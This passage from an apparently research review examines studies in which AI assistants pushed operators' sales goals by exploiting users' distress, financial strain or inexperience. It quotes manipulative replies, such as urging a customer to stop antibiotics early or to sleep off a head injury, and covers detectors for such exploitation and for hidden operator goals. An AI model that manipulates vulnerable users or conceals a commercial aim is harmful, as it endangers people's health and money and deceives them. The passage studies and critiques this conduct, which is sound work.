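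Most replies that pushed the operator's option did not use the customer's situation to do it. Across the open models' replies with no goal and with an overt goal, 9.1% pushed the option and used the customer's disclosure to do it. Even if all of these came from the overt-goal half, they would make up about 18% of that half, or a third of its replies that pushed.

The averages also combine two kinds of goal that gave different results. Some goals were costlier or faster options, such as paying to choose a seat, and others skipped a protective step, such as an independent inspection of a used car. In the open models with an overt goal, targeting of distress was 14.5 points for costlier or faster options but only 1.7 for skipping a protection. Targeting of financial strain was 5.7 points for costlier or faster options and 12.7 for skipping a protection. The assistants seem to have used a weakness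 mainly where it made a plausible argument for the goal, since an assistant can offer anxious people relief for a price and tell poor people that a precaution is a waste of money.

### What the control customer gives away

Assistants may still exploit novices despite the result for low knowledge, because that result compares novices with a customer who claims to understand the subject. An assistant can exploit that claim too, for example by telling her that someone with her experience hardly needs an inspection. If the goal increased levers by 10 points among novices and by 13.4 among self-described experts, targeting would be −3.4 even though the assistant exploited both groups. To find out how it treats novices in particular, the researchers would need a third customer who says nothing about her knowledge.

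The label also misses the most obvious way to exploit ignorance, which is to make a one-sided or false claim that a novice can't check. The assistant need not mention her inexperience to do this, so the reply would count as a push but not as a lever. Novices may also get worse answers from assistants that aren't selling anything. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that models answered less accurately when the user had less education or weaker English.

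The two messages in the distress pair differ in time pressure as well as emotion, because the calm customer also writes "can take my time". Assistants may have used fewer levers with her because it is hard to rush someone who is in no hurry, so the 6.7-point difference cannot be attributed to distress alone.

A user who says "money is not an issue" invites the assistant to suggest something expensive. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), 13 models with access to a user's profile or emails recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The models had no sales goal and the requests were identical, but eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference was $198 for a flight.

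Sales instructions can have a similar effect. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants on a booking site would recommend a sponsor's flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments, mostly with other models. When the site earned a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of users who had $500 and 93% of users who had $200,000. This could explain why Jiang and colleagues found that assistants targeted financial strain less when the goal was a costlier or faster option, since customers with money to spare also gave the assistant a selling point.

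Maier and colleagues told assistants to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, and had users describe financial distress. By their count, ten open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200. They counted replies that contained certain words, including "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would also count. After checking 30 replies, they put the overcount below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish such a low figure. Every user in the test was in distress, so it cannot show whether the assistants would have promoted the lenders in the same way to better-off users.

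### Matching the argument to the weakness

Jiang and colleagues had a language model sort 50,000 of the lever sentences by tactic. For each disclosure, the most common tactic was the same in the open and closed models. The examples below come from replies to vulnerable customers.

| Disclosure | Most common tactic | Operator's goal in one example | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Emotional relief (69–70%) | Sleep off a head injury instead of going to hospital | Since the customer felt so overwhelmed, the best thing was to rest in a dark room |
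| Financial strain | Presenting the choice as a saving or investment (72–77%) | Stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four | "Save your hard-earned money and get back to your shifts!" |
| Low knowledge | Flattery, and appeals to authority or to what others do | Buy a used car without an independent inspection | Many customers in the same situation skip the inspection and are happy |
| Nobody to ask | Offering to be someone the customer can rely on (44–46%) | Subscribe to technical support for $30 a month | The plan is like having a friendly expert "available just for you" |

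Some of these sentences would be reasonable in another context. A person with little money may well be right to skip an optional service, and someone with nobody to ask may benefit from a support line. The customer taking antibiotics does have little money, but that is a poor reason to abandon a treatment. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would probably cover that reply, since it misrepresents the remaining pills as "mostly just an expensive precaution". It is less clear whether the definition covers the reply about the support plan, because what the assistant says about the plan may be true.

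Control customers could also receive dangerous advice, so an assistant that does not target anyone can still do serious harm. When the system prompt described the goal as company policy, one Gemini model urged a calm customer to have spinal surgery without a second opinion and said that the company's medical and legal teams backed the plan. The Gemini models cited company policy, management or the legal team in 11% to 29% of their replies to this kind of prompt.

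The study measured what assistants say, but no real customers read the replies, so it can't show whether people would comply. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model uses manipulative techniques does not reliably predict how much it influences people. A customer who is short of money might see through the argument about antibiotics more easily than a wealthy one, because they have heard many bad offers presented as savings. The experiment also used only single replies to two-option questions, and every goal conflicted with the model's own recommendation, whereas many real sales goals will agree with it.

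### Large differences between models

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's option more when they had a goal, and 12 targeted users who revealed distress or financial strain. With an overt goal, the three Gemini models pushed the option in 86% to 91% of replies. The newest of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for financial strain, far above the average for the open models.

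OpenAI's models varied more. GPT-4.1-mini pushed the goal in 66.9% of replies and targeted both weaknesses. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31.3%, and its targeting of financial strain was −6.7 points with an overt goal and −12.0 when it could earn points. In one conversation, it advised a customer short of money not to pay $120 for seat selection on a 90-minute flight, although the operator wanted it to sell that option. The negative figures could mean that it avoided using people's poverty against them, that it used other people's wealth as a selling point, or both.

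GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any system prompt. Jiang and colleagues see these two models as evidence that developers can build in safeguards. That seems right for the conflicts they tested, but the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-6.1-sol would follow a harmless sales goal consistent with its own advice.

### What an outsider can detect

A regulator or consumer group usually sees only the conversation, not the system prompt, so Jiang and colleagues tested whether software could distinguish replies that exploited a customer's disclosure to push an option from replies that pushed it in other ways. The test had equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. Language models without special training were right at most 62% of the time on average. Smaller models trained on labelled examples reached 79% from the reply alone and 83%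 when they also saw the customer's message. These smaller models were trained only on replies from open models but did at least as well on replies from GPT and Gemini.

The same reply can count as exploitation or not depending on the customer's situation, as with the two travellers and the midnight deadline. When the researchers kept the replies but replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, the exploitation label changed for 4,226 replies. On these, a detector that saw only the reply could do no better than chance, while one that also saw the customer's message was right 96.1% of the time. But the test partly measures whether the reply fits the message. For example, a sentence that begins "given how tight money is" cannot exploit the situation of a customer who has just said that money is no problem, because it gets that situation wrong.

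Detectors of exploitative pushes were least reliable for vulnerable customers. In the open models' replies to people short of money, the best detector missed 28.6% of these pushes, compared with 10.4% for the control customers. Sympathetic and exploitative sentences about someone's budget use much the same words. Detectors also did worse on types of weakness absent from their training data, so one trained on examples involving money and anxiety might miss the exploitation of grief.

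In the set where 9.1% of replies were exploitative, one of the better detectors found 67% of them, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. In 1,000 replies, it would catch about 61 of the 91 exploitative ones and wrongly flag about 32 others. Half of the replies in that set came from assistants with an overt sales goal. If exploitation is less common on real websites, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

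Establishing that an operator caused the exploitation is harder still, because models sometimes push an option without being given a goal. Two people judged 100 pushes, half from tests with an overt goal and half from tests with a hidden one. They were right about whether there was a goal in 64% and 80% of the overt cases, but 56% and 66% of the hidden ones. A trained detector's accuracy fell from 88% with overt goals to 58% with hidden ones. Detectors trained on hidden goals did much better, but an auditor can't know in advance how a company will tell its assistant to hide one. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up instead of inferring them from the assistant's replies.

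## Measuring vulnerability in conversations and in safety ratings

Jiang and colleagues identified customers as anxious or poor through a sentence in the customer's message, but researchers who study real people have to measure vulnerability. A measure taken at the wrong time or based on the wrong material can create a false difference between groups or hide a real one.

### Four kinds of measure

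| Measure | What it captures | When to take it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting trait, from a questionnaire | How someone usually thinks and behaves | Before the person talks to the assistant | People misjudge themselves, and a trait says little about how they are today |
| Passing state, such as distress or fatigue | How someone is at the moment of the decision | Just before the conversation | It goes out of date within hours, and the conversation may change it |
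| Circumstance, such as debt or isolation | The pressures on someone and the help available | Before the conversation, and recently enough to be true | People hide it, and the same circumstance affects them differently |
| Observed behaviour | What someone reveals or does while using the assistant | During the conversation, but before the influence under study | It misses people who reveal nothing, and may be a reaction to the assistant |

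Loneliness could go in any of the first three rows. Some people are lonely for most of their lives, and others for a month after a divorce. A man who lives alone on a remote farm is isolated whether or not he feels lonely. Researchers who find that "lonely" people are easier to persuade therefore need to specify which of these they measured.

Jones and colleagues gave people the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale after the conversations. This timing is a problem even for a trait, and a bigger one for a state such as distress. A researcher who measures distress only after a conversation can't tell whether it made the person easier to influence or the assistant caused it.

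*Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of people who use Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters. Participants answered questions about loneliness and social support twice, so the researchers could see how the answers changed over time. To save participants effort, the researchers measured each concept with only one question, choosing the one most closely tied to it from a longer validated questionnaire. However, a bad day or a misreading can easily affect a single answer, and some of the evidence that supports a full questionnaire doesn't apply to one question taken from it.

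Researchers can measure vulnerability from people's behaviour instead of using questionnaires. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) sorts what users tell companion chatbots into categories that include emotional distress and seeking help with a personal problem. This captures users' state when it matters. However, it makes open people look more vulnerable than reserved ones, and someone who asks for help with a debt may be coping better than someone who hides one.

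### Predicting compliance from compliance

Asif and colleagues' Behavioral Vulnerability Index treats compliance with the assistant's suggestions as a sign of vulnerability. Such an index can describe how people reacted, but it cannot independently predict compliance, because compliance is already part of the score.

Suppose 1,000 people each receive ten suggestions and toss a coin to decide whether to follow each one, so that nobody is more compliant than anybody else. A researcher then labels the half who followed the most suggestions "vulnerable". On average, this half follows about 62% of the suggestions and the other half about 38%. The difference of nearly 25 percentage points comes entirely from grouping people by how many suggestions they followed.

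If the researcher gave everyone ten new suggestions, both halves would follow about 50% of them. Behaviour in one set of tasks can therefore be a fair predictor of behaviour in another. But a successful prediction would show only that people who complied before tend to comply again. To learn why, the researcher would still need to separately measure their knowledge, state or circumstances.

### Vulnerability in 1.5 million conversations

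*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured vulnerability from behaviour on a much larger scale, covering about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The study came largely from Anthropic, which makes Claude.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation on seven scales. Three covered what the researchers call disempowerment potential, the potential to lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. The other four covered "amplifying factors" that might make this more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the AI, dependence on it, and treatment of it as an authority.

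| Vulnerability | What the rater looked for |
|---|---|
| None | A stable user with good judgement, enough support and manageable stress |
| Mild | Some stress, but the user copes well and still has support |
| Moderate | Acute distress, a major disruption in the user's life, or a reduced capacity to make decisions |
| Severe | A severely reduced capacity, as in an acute crisis or immediate danger |

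About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and roughly 31,000, or 2% of the total, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving severe vulnerability. These figures are for conversations, not people, and someone in a crisis may start several in a week.

The scale combines users' mental states with their circumstances. The summaries of severe cases mention suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but also bereavement, abuse, lost housing and financial collapse, often several at once. A high rating therefore doesn't show whether a user's distress, debt or isolation matters most. Fiction was also hard to rate. One group of conversations rated as moderate consisted of long role-plays about characters who harmed themselves, and it was mostly unclear whether the writers were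 distressed.

To check the model's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings to compare. The person's and the model's ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of the right answer except in severe cases.

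Both figures also pool the seven scales. Agreement varied between scales, and 50 conversations are too few to estimate it precisely for vulnerability alone. If exact agreement on vulnerability was 74%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 84%. Only one person rated the conversations, so the data don't show how often two people would have agreed.

### Why vulnerable users had worse conversations

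Disempowerment potential became steadily more common with each level of user vulnerability. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those with more vulnerable users also more often showed signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written.

The association has several possible explanations besides vulnerability making people more susceptible. The subject of the conversation may account for some of it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People discussing a divorce are more likely to be distressed than people fixing code, and they ask more questions about who is right and what to do. Long conversations may add to the association because they give users more time to reveal a crisis and the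 assistant more time to say something harmful.

The assistant's replies could also make a user more vulnerable. In some conversations, the assistant repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agencies were following them. Fifty such replies could frighten someone who was fairly calm at the start.

Finally, the ratings are not independent, because the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the assistant's behaviour from the same conversation. Its instructions for rating distorted beliefs were to treat an assistant's unjustified agreement as more serious in a mental health crisis and to consider the user's possible distress. The same reply could therefore receive a worse rating because the user was vulnerable. This makes sense for finding the most dangerous conversations, but it builds part of the association between vulnerability and worse ratings into the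 measure.

Sharma and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they recommend randomised trials and interviews with users. They are also cautious about a rise in vulnerability between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. People's lives had not necessarily become harder, since users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable users may have begun leaving ratings.

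Simulated users can remove some of these ambiguities. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports tests in which simulated users with different mental health problems made six kinds of request. Chatbots behaved worse towards them than towards a simulated healthy adult making the same kinds of request, so the subject alone cannot explain the difference. The effect of each problem also depended on the request. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally received less worrying replies, except when they tried to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky. A single vulnerability score would hide this pattern. However, tests with simulated users cannot show how a real person would respond to the chatbot.

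### How misclassification shrinks a difference

Even a fairly accurate classifier can make a large difference between real people look small. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable, and a classifier finds 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it flags 400 of the 500 who are vulnerable and 950 of the 9,500 who are not. Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged users, or about 30%, are vulnerable.

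Now suppose that a false deadline raises same-day purchases by 30 percentage points among vulnerable users and 10 points among the others. The true interaction effect is 20 points. A researcher who compares flagged users with cleared ones will find something much smaller:

- flagged users: 0.296 × 30 + 0.704 × 10 = 15.9 points
- cleared users, of whom 1.2% are vulnerable: 0.012 × 30 + 0.988 × 10 = 10.2 points
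- difference: 15.9 − 10.2 = 5.7 points

The deadline affects vulnerable people three times as much as others, but the study would report a difference of about 6 points. To detect that difference, it would also need about five times as many participants as it would if it identified vulnerable people perfectly.

When few people are vulnerable, false alarms do more damage than missed cases:

| Classifier | Flagged users per 10,000 | Share of them truly vulnerable | Apparent difference |
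|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 80%, clears 90% of the rest | 1,350 | 30% | 5.7 pp |
| Finds 100%, clears 90% of the rest | 1,450 | 34% | 6.9 pp |
| Finds 80%, clears 99% of the rest | 495 | 81% | 16.0 pp |

A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them, but a small mistake in those rates can change the result substantially. If the first classifier cleared 95% of the other users instead of 90%, an apparent difference of 5.7 points would correspond to a true difference of 13 points, not 20. A researcher could not reliably distinguish between those two rates by checking 50 conversations.

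Severe vulnerability is rare, so even a small error rate matters. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly gave that rating to 0.2% of other conversations, more than half of the one in 300 conversations it rated severe would be false alarms. The human check cannot rule this out, because the researchers deliberately included many apparently severe cases in it.

These calculations assume that people the classifier wrongly flags respond like other people who aren't vulnerable. If it tends to flag people who sound agreeable, and agreeable people are easier to persuade, its mistakes could exaggerate the difference instead of shrinking it.

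### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) used fictional users to avoid misclassifying real ones. They recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to describe imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 facts, including age, income, debt, health, education and social contacts. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as low income, isolation and a chronic illness. They chose three clients at each level for each of eight topics, which ranged from managing debt to losing weight.

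Three AI models answered general questions on these topics without any information about the clients. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a client profile and again for particular clients. The answers stayed the same, so any change in the ratings came from the rater's information about the clients and the researchers' instructions for judging.

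| Advice | Rating without a profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |

For highly vulnerable clients, the ratings fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". One of these clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. When asked how to lose weight without a gym, a model suggested eating fewer calories than one burns and weighing oneself once or twice a week. It mentioned a history of disordered eating only at the end. Most adults could follow this advice safely, but it could trigger a relapse in her.

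Another example is less convincing. A single father with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the model told him to put it in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues correctly object that his debt would cost him more than the savings would earn, but the same answer also told him to pay off his credit cards.

Part of the two-point fall may come from the instructions for rating with a profile, which allowed o3 to subtract a point for highly vulnerable clients and add one for clients with low vulnerability. If o3 always did so, the rule would account for about half of the fall and most of the roughly 2.5-point gap between the two groups. The published averages don't show how often o3 applied it.

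Kempermann and colleagues did not compare o3's ratings with those of human experts. They regard the similar pattern across models and topics as preliminary evidence that the ratings are reliable. But o3 produced all the ratings under the same instructions, so a bias in o3 or in the instructions would also produce a consistent pattern. The anorexia example is better evidence for their main point, because a reader can see why the advice is dangerous without relying on a score.

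The study also measures vulnerability only by how much harm advice could do if someone followed it, not by how likely they are to follow it. The father and the teenager might be no easier to persuade than anyone else, but following the advice could still harm them more.

### When users describe their circumstances

In practice, people often tell an assistant something about themselves. To test whether this solves the problem, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a client's profile to the question. They used either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention.

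The two methods gave similar results, partly because they selected mostly the same facts. On average, 4.5 of the five facts matched for health topics and 3.75 for finance. Professionals' agreement with one another, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for drinking and other risky habits. It is therefore much clearer what an assistant should ask users about debt than about risky habits such as drinking.

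Safety ratings of the models' advice to highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4 when the question included five facts about the client. The table shows the average gap between ratings with and without the full profile for these clients, when the question included the facts that professionals ranked highest.

| Advice to highly vulnerable clients | Gap with no facts disclosed | Gap with five facts disclosed |
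|---|---|---|
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Kempermann and colleagues describe the effect of disclosure as minimal, but it closed about half the gap or more in finance and over a third in health. Some of that narrowing may reflect stricter rating rather than better advice, because the rater without a profile could still read the client's question and learned something about the client when it contained five facts.

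Real users may disclose less than these clients did, or leave out the fact that matters most. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tests whether models adapt their answers to a user's profile, but it assumes the model already has the profile. A model could pass such a test and still give dangerous dieting advice to a teenager who doesn't mention her anorexia.

### Does measuring vulnerability make it easier to exploit?

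Finding out whether an assistant harms people in debt or distress requires identifying those people. A list of them would be just as useful to a lender or a fraudster, and a better measure would make it more valuable. A label such as "severely vulnerable" may also remain in a database long after the crisis has passed.

One reply is that the information already exists. People tell assistants about their debts and divorces, and the models in Jiang and colleagues' tests needed only one sentence to start using such a disclosure against the customer. Refusing to measure vulnerability would not stop this and would keep auditors from noticing it. This is a good argument for auditing but not for keeping the vulnerability labels, because a column in a table of customers is easier to search, sell or steal than a remark in one conversation.

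Researchers can also analyze conversations without anyone reading them. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, a tool in which language models rate and group conversations, then write summaries that leave out identifying details. Nobody read the transcripts in the main sample. This protects users from employees who might read their conversations, but not from a company that uses the same classifier for sales. The researchers published their rating instructions so that others could compare assistants from different companies, but manipulators could use the instructions too.

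Privacy restrictions also limit research. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not tell a user who was having one terrible evening from one who had been in crisis for months, or check later whether someone regretted taking the assistant's advice.

Invented clients are a sensible way to test what assistants say because they avoid the privacy problem entirely. Studying how people react requires volunteers, since invented clients can't show this. Researchers can ask volunteers for consent, collect only the characteristics they intend to compare, withhold this information from the assistant and delete it afterwards. However, the people who agree to take part may be less distressed or less secretive than those who refuse.

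Kempermann and colleagues suggest that users could donate their conversations as evidence of everyday use. They also point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to data held by the largest online platforms and search engines. Researchers could get a chatbot's data this way only if the law treats the chatbot as one of these services. This access would let outsiders check a company's claims about its vulnerable users, but it would also let more people see the most sensitive conversations.

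## How to design an evaluation that compares groups of users

No experiment described so far uses the same manipulative conversation to compare novices with experts, hurried people with unhurried people, and vulnerable people with others. Akbulut and colleagues tested financial literacy only after the conversation, Jones and colleagues included few experts, and nobody randomised the time available for a persuasive chat. A single evaluation could make all three comparisons, but it would need far more participants than most studies recruit. The design below and its results are hypothetical.

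### A choice between two funds

Participants decide where to invest an imaginary £1,000 for 20 years. Two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.4%. If the shares grow by 6% a year, the expensive fund ends up worth about £630 less, so the cheaper one is better for everybody, however much risk they like. The expensive fund launched earlier, so its brochure can truthfully show a larger gain since launch, which is meant to make it tempting.

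Everyone gets a fact sheet with the fees and holdings. The researchers then randomly assign people to one of three groups, or arms:

- *Hidden goal.* An assistant has instructions to get people to choose the expensive fund without revealing that aim.
- *Neutral assistant.* The same model has instructions to help people compare the funds.
- *No AI.* People study the fact sheet alone for the same length of time.

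The outcome is whether someone chooses the expensive fund. The researchers should not ask people to choose a fund before the conversation, because forming a judgement first may protect them, as it seemed to protect the doctors in Xu's study of skin conditions.

| Share choosing the expensive fund | No AI | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge | 30% | 22% | 34% | +12 pp |
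| Low knowledge | 50% | 30% | 60% | +30 pp |

The no-AI arm measures how often people choose badly without an assistant. Half of the novices do, so the assistant with the hidden goal does not account for all of the 60% who choose badly when they use it.

The neutral arm helps identify general suggestibility, the tendency to follow advice whatever its quality. Compared with no AI, the neutral assistant lowers bad choices by 20 points among novices and 8 among experts, while the assistant with a hidden goal raises them by 10 and 4. Novices respond two and a half times as strongly as experts in both directions, which suggests that they follow all advice more readily. If the neutral assistant had helped both groups equally but the one with a hidden goal had misled mainly novices, that would suggest that novices are especially susceptible to misleading advice.

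A fourth arm could separate manipulation from bad advice given openly, which even this comparison does not do. In that arm, the assistant would disclose its commission and make only accurate arguments for the expensive fund. The difference between that arm and the hidden-goal arm would show how much concealment and manipulative techniques add to the assistant's influence.

### Measuring some differences and creating others

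A week before the conversation, participants take a quiz on fees, compound interest and past returns, and say whether they have missed a bill payment in the last three months. Just before the conversation, they rate how distressed and tired they are. The assistant receives none of this information. The researchers keep recruiting until each group has its planned number of people, because an open invitation would probably attract few people in financial trouble.

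They then randomise the time limit and the topic of a ten-minute lesson. Half of the participants get half the time that people with similar knowledge needed in a pilot study, and the others get twice the time those people needed. Setting the limits separately for novices and experts keeps a short limit from putting more pressure on novices than on experts. Half of the participants also receive a lesson on fund fees, while the others receive one on the history of coins.

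*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar briefing with 274 people. Some spent about 15 minutes role-playing a language model in training, and others watched a video on the history of AI. An assistant then asked them to donate to a charity, asked for money without a specific cause, or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99).

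It taught people about AI rather than about charities or hotels, so it mostly added to what Friestad and Wright call knowledge of the persuader. Persuasion fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. A briefing can therefore make people resist worthwhile requests as well as dubious ones. The neutral arm would show whether the lesson on fees had this side effect.

### Which comparisons show causes

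| Comparison | Why people differ | What a difference in the assistant's effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Short or long time limit | Random assignment | Time changes the effect |
| Lesson on fees or on coins | Random assignment | The lesson changes the effect |
| High or low quiz score | Education, work and interests | The assistant affects one group more |
| Missed a bill or did not | Income, luck, health and much else | The assistant affects one group more |

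The last two comparisons are partly causal. Because researchers randomly assign who uses the assistant with the hidden goal, they can establish how much it harms people in debt and how much it harms others, but not whether debt causes the difference. People who miss payments may also be younger, more tired or less used to financial products, and statistical adjustment removes only the differences that researchers measured.

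A company trying to reduce the harm needs to know why one group is more affected than another. For example, teaching users about fees will not help if the problem is exhaustion. A regulator deciding whom to protect may not need to know why.

The randomised lesson tests a narrower question than the quiz does, because ten minutes of teaching cannot give someone an investment adviser's expertise. If high scorers resisted the assistant but newly taught novices did not, knowledge might need years of practice to become useful, or some other difference might explain the high scorers' resistance.

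Assignment also stops being fully random if people change groups or leave. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues moved participants to the AI adviser if no human partner turned up within three minutes, and 66 of the 141 people in the AI groups had been moved this way. This may not have affected the results, but people who join a study at quiet hours could differ from the rest. In the fund study, the more likely problem is that novices with a short time limit give up. The researchers should count everyone they assigned and report how many left each arm.

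### How many people the study needs

A study has 80% power if it would detect a true effect of a given size four times out of five. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. In a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, 80% power requires the true effect to be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power).

For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, each person's answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. With *N* people in two equal arms, the standard error of the overall effect is 2 × 0.5/√*N*, or 1/√*N*. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

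*N* = 7.84 / *d*²

An effect of 10 percentage points therefore needs 7.84/0.01 = 784 people, or 392 in each arm.

An interaction effect carries the chance errors of two estimates, one for each group. If a share *f* of participants belongs to one group, the squared standard error of the difference is 1/(*fN*) + 1/((1 − *f*)*N*), which simplifies to 1/(*f*(1 − *f*)*N*). The formula becomes

*N* = 7.84 / (*f*(1 − *f*)*d*²)

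where *d* is now the difference between the two groups' effects.

| Difference between the groups' effects | Groups of equal size | One group is 20% of the sample | One group is 5% of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 12,544 | 19,600 | 66,021 |
| 10 pp | 3,136 | 4,900 | 16,505 |
| 20 pp | 784 | 1,225 | 4,126 |

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains the increase from 784 to 12,544 people. The standard error of an interaction effect is twice that of the overall effect, which quadruples the required sample. The post also assumes the interaction effect is half as large as the overall effect, which quadruples the sample again. If the assistant moved one group by 20 points and the other not at all, the average effect would be 10 points, the interaction effect would be 20, and 784 people would be enough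 for both.

A study with 80% power to detect a 10-point overall effect has only about 10% power to detect a 5-point interaction. If such a study finds a significant interaction in the right direction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large (with 784 people, around 17 points instead of 5). Small studies can therefore lead to alarming claims about vulnerable groups as well as false reassurance.

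Most studies are too small to detect interactions reliably. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reviewed 159 recent studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% for interactions of a typical size. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues aimed for 50 decision-makers in each of four groups. For outcomes near 50%, a sample of that size would reliably detect only an interaction of about 40 percentage points or more. That is enough people to detect an effect as large as that of feedback on the assistant's answers, but far too few to detect a moderate effect of expertise.

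The figures in the table cover only the hidden-goal and neutral arms. Adding a no-AI arm of the same size would raise the total from 12,544 participants to 18,816. Randomising time limits and lessons requires no extra participants, since everyone can count towards both comparisons. But testing whether a short time limit harms novices more than experts means comparing two interaction effects, and detecting a 5-point difference between them would require about 50,000 people in the two AI arms.

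When 20% of users are vulnerable, recruiting equal numbers of vulnerable and other users reduces the required sample by about 7,000. Researchers would still have to screen about 31,000 people to find the 6,272 vulnerable ones. They would also need to weight each group by its share of users when calculating the average effect, because vulnerable people would make up half of the sample but only a fifth of users.

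A study also needs fewer participants if each person makes one decision with the neutral assistant and another with the manipulative one. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reports simulations in which combining comparisons within and between people in this way increased power by 75%. Asif and colleagues also compared people with themselves, and balanced the order of the tasks. Balancing evens out the effects of practice and fatigue, but someone who notices the first assistant's manipulation may distrust the second. The fund study should therefore use a separate group for each assistant unless a pilot shows that the order hardly matters.

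### Deciding on the analysis beforehand

If the researchers test four moderators (time, the lesson, quiz score and missed bills) at the 5% threshold, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive when none of the moderators matters and the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by four lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point difference from 12,544 to about 17,800. The researchers can avoid the larger sample by choosing one main comparison and labeling the rest as exploratory.

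Preregistration, publishing the plan before collecting data, makes that choice credible. The plan should name the main comparison, the expected direction, the quiz score that separates the groups, the rules for excluding people, and percentage points as the scale. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes an imaginary researcher without such a plan who, disappointed, splits participants by their fathers' age, finds a significant result and declares success.

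Data Colada also warns against concluding that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose the hidden goal raises the rate of bad choices by 12 percentage points among 392 novices and 7 points among 392 experts. Each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the first is significant and the second is not. But the difference between the groups is 5 points, with a standard error of about 7, and could easily be due to chance.

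For each group, the report should give the rate in every arm and the effect in percentage points with its confidence interval. Readers who prefer odds ratios can calculate them from the rates. If the report includes only a statement such as "novices were more susceptible (P = 0.03)", readers can't tell how much more susceptible novices were or whether experts were also affected.

### Debriefing and following up

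After the choice, participants learn what the assistant was trying to do and why the cheaper fund was better. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz. The quiz is especially useful here because an explanation full of financial terms could correct the experts' beliefs but leave the novices misled.

People may also pass the quiz but later return to the false belief. The researchers should contact them after a week and after a month, offer a new pair of funds, and ask whether they have made any real investments since. They should also ask whether taking part caused lasting distress or made participants stop trusting good advice. The follow-up can't measure how long manipulation lasts when nobody corrects it. Measuring that would require leaving people misled, which is hard to justify when their savings are at stake.

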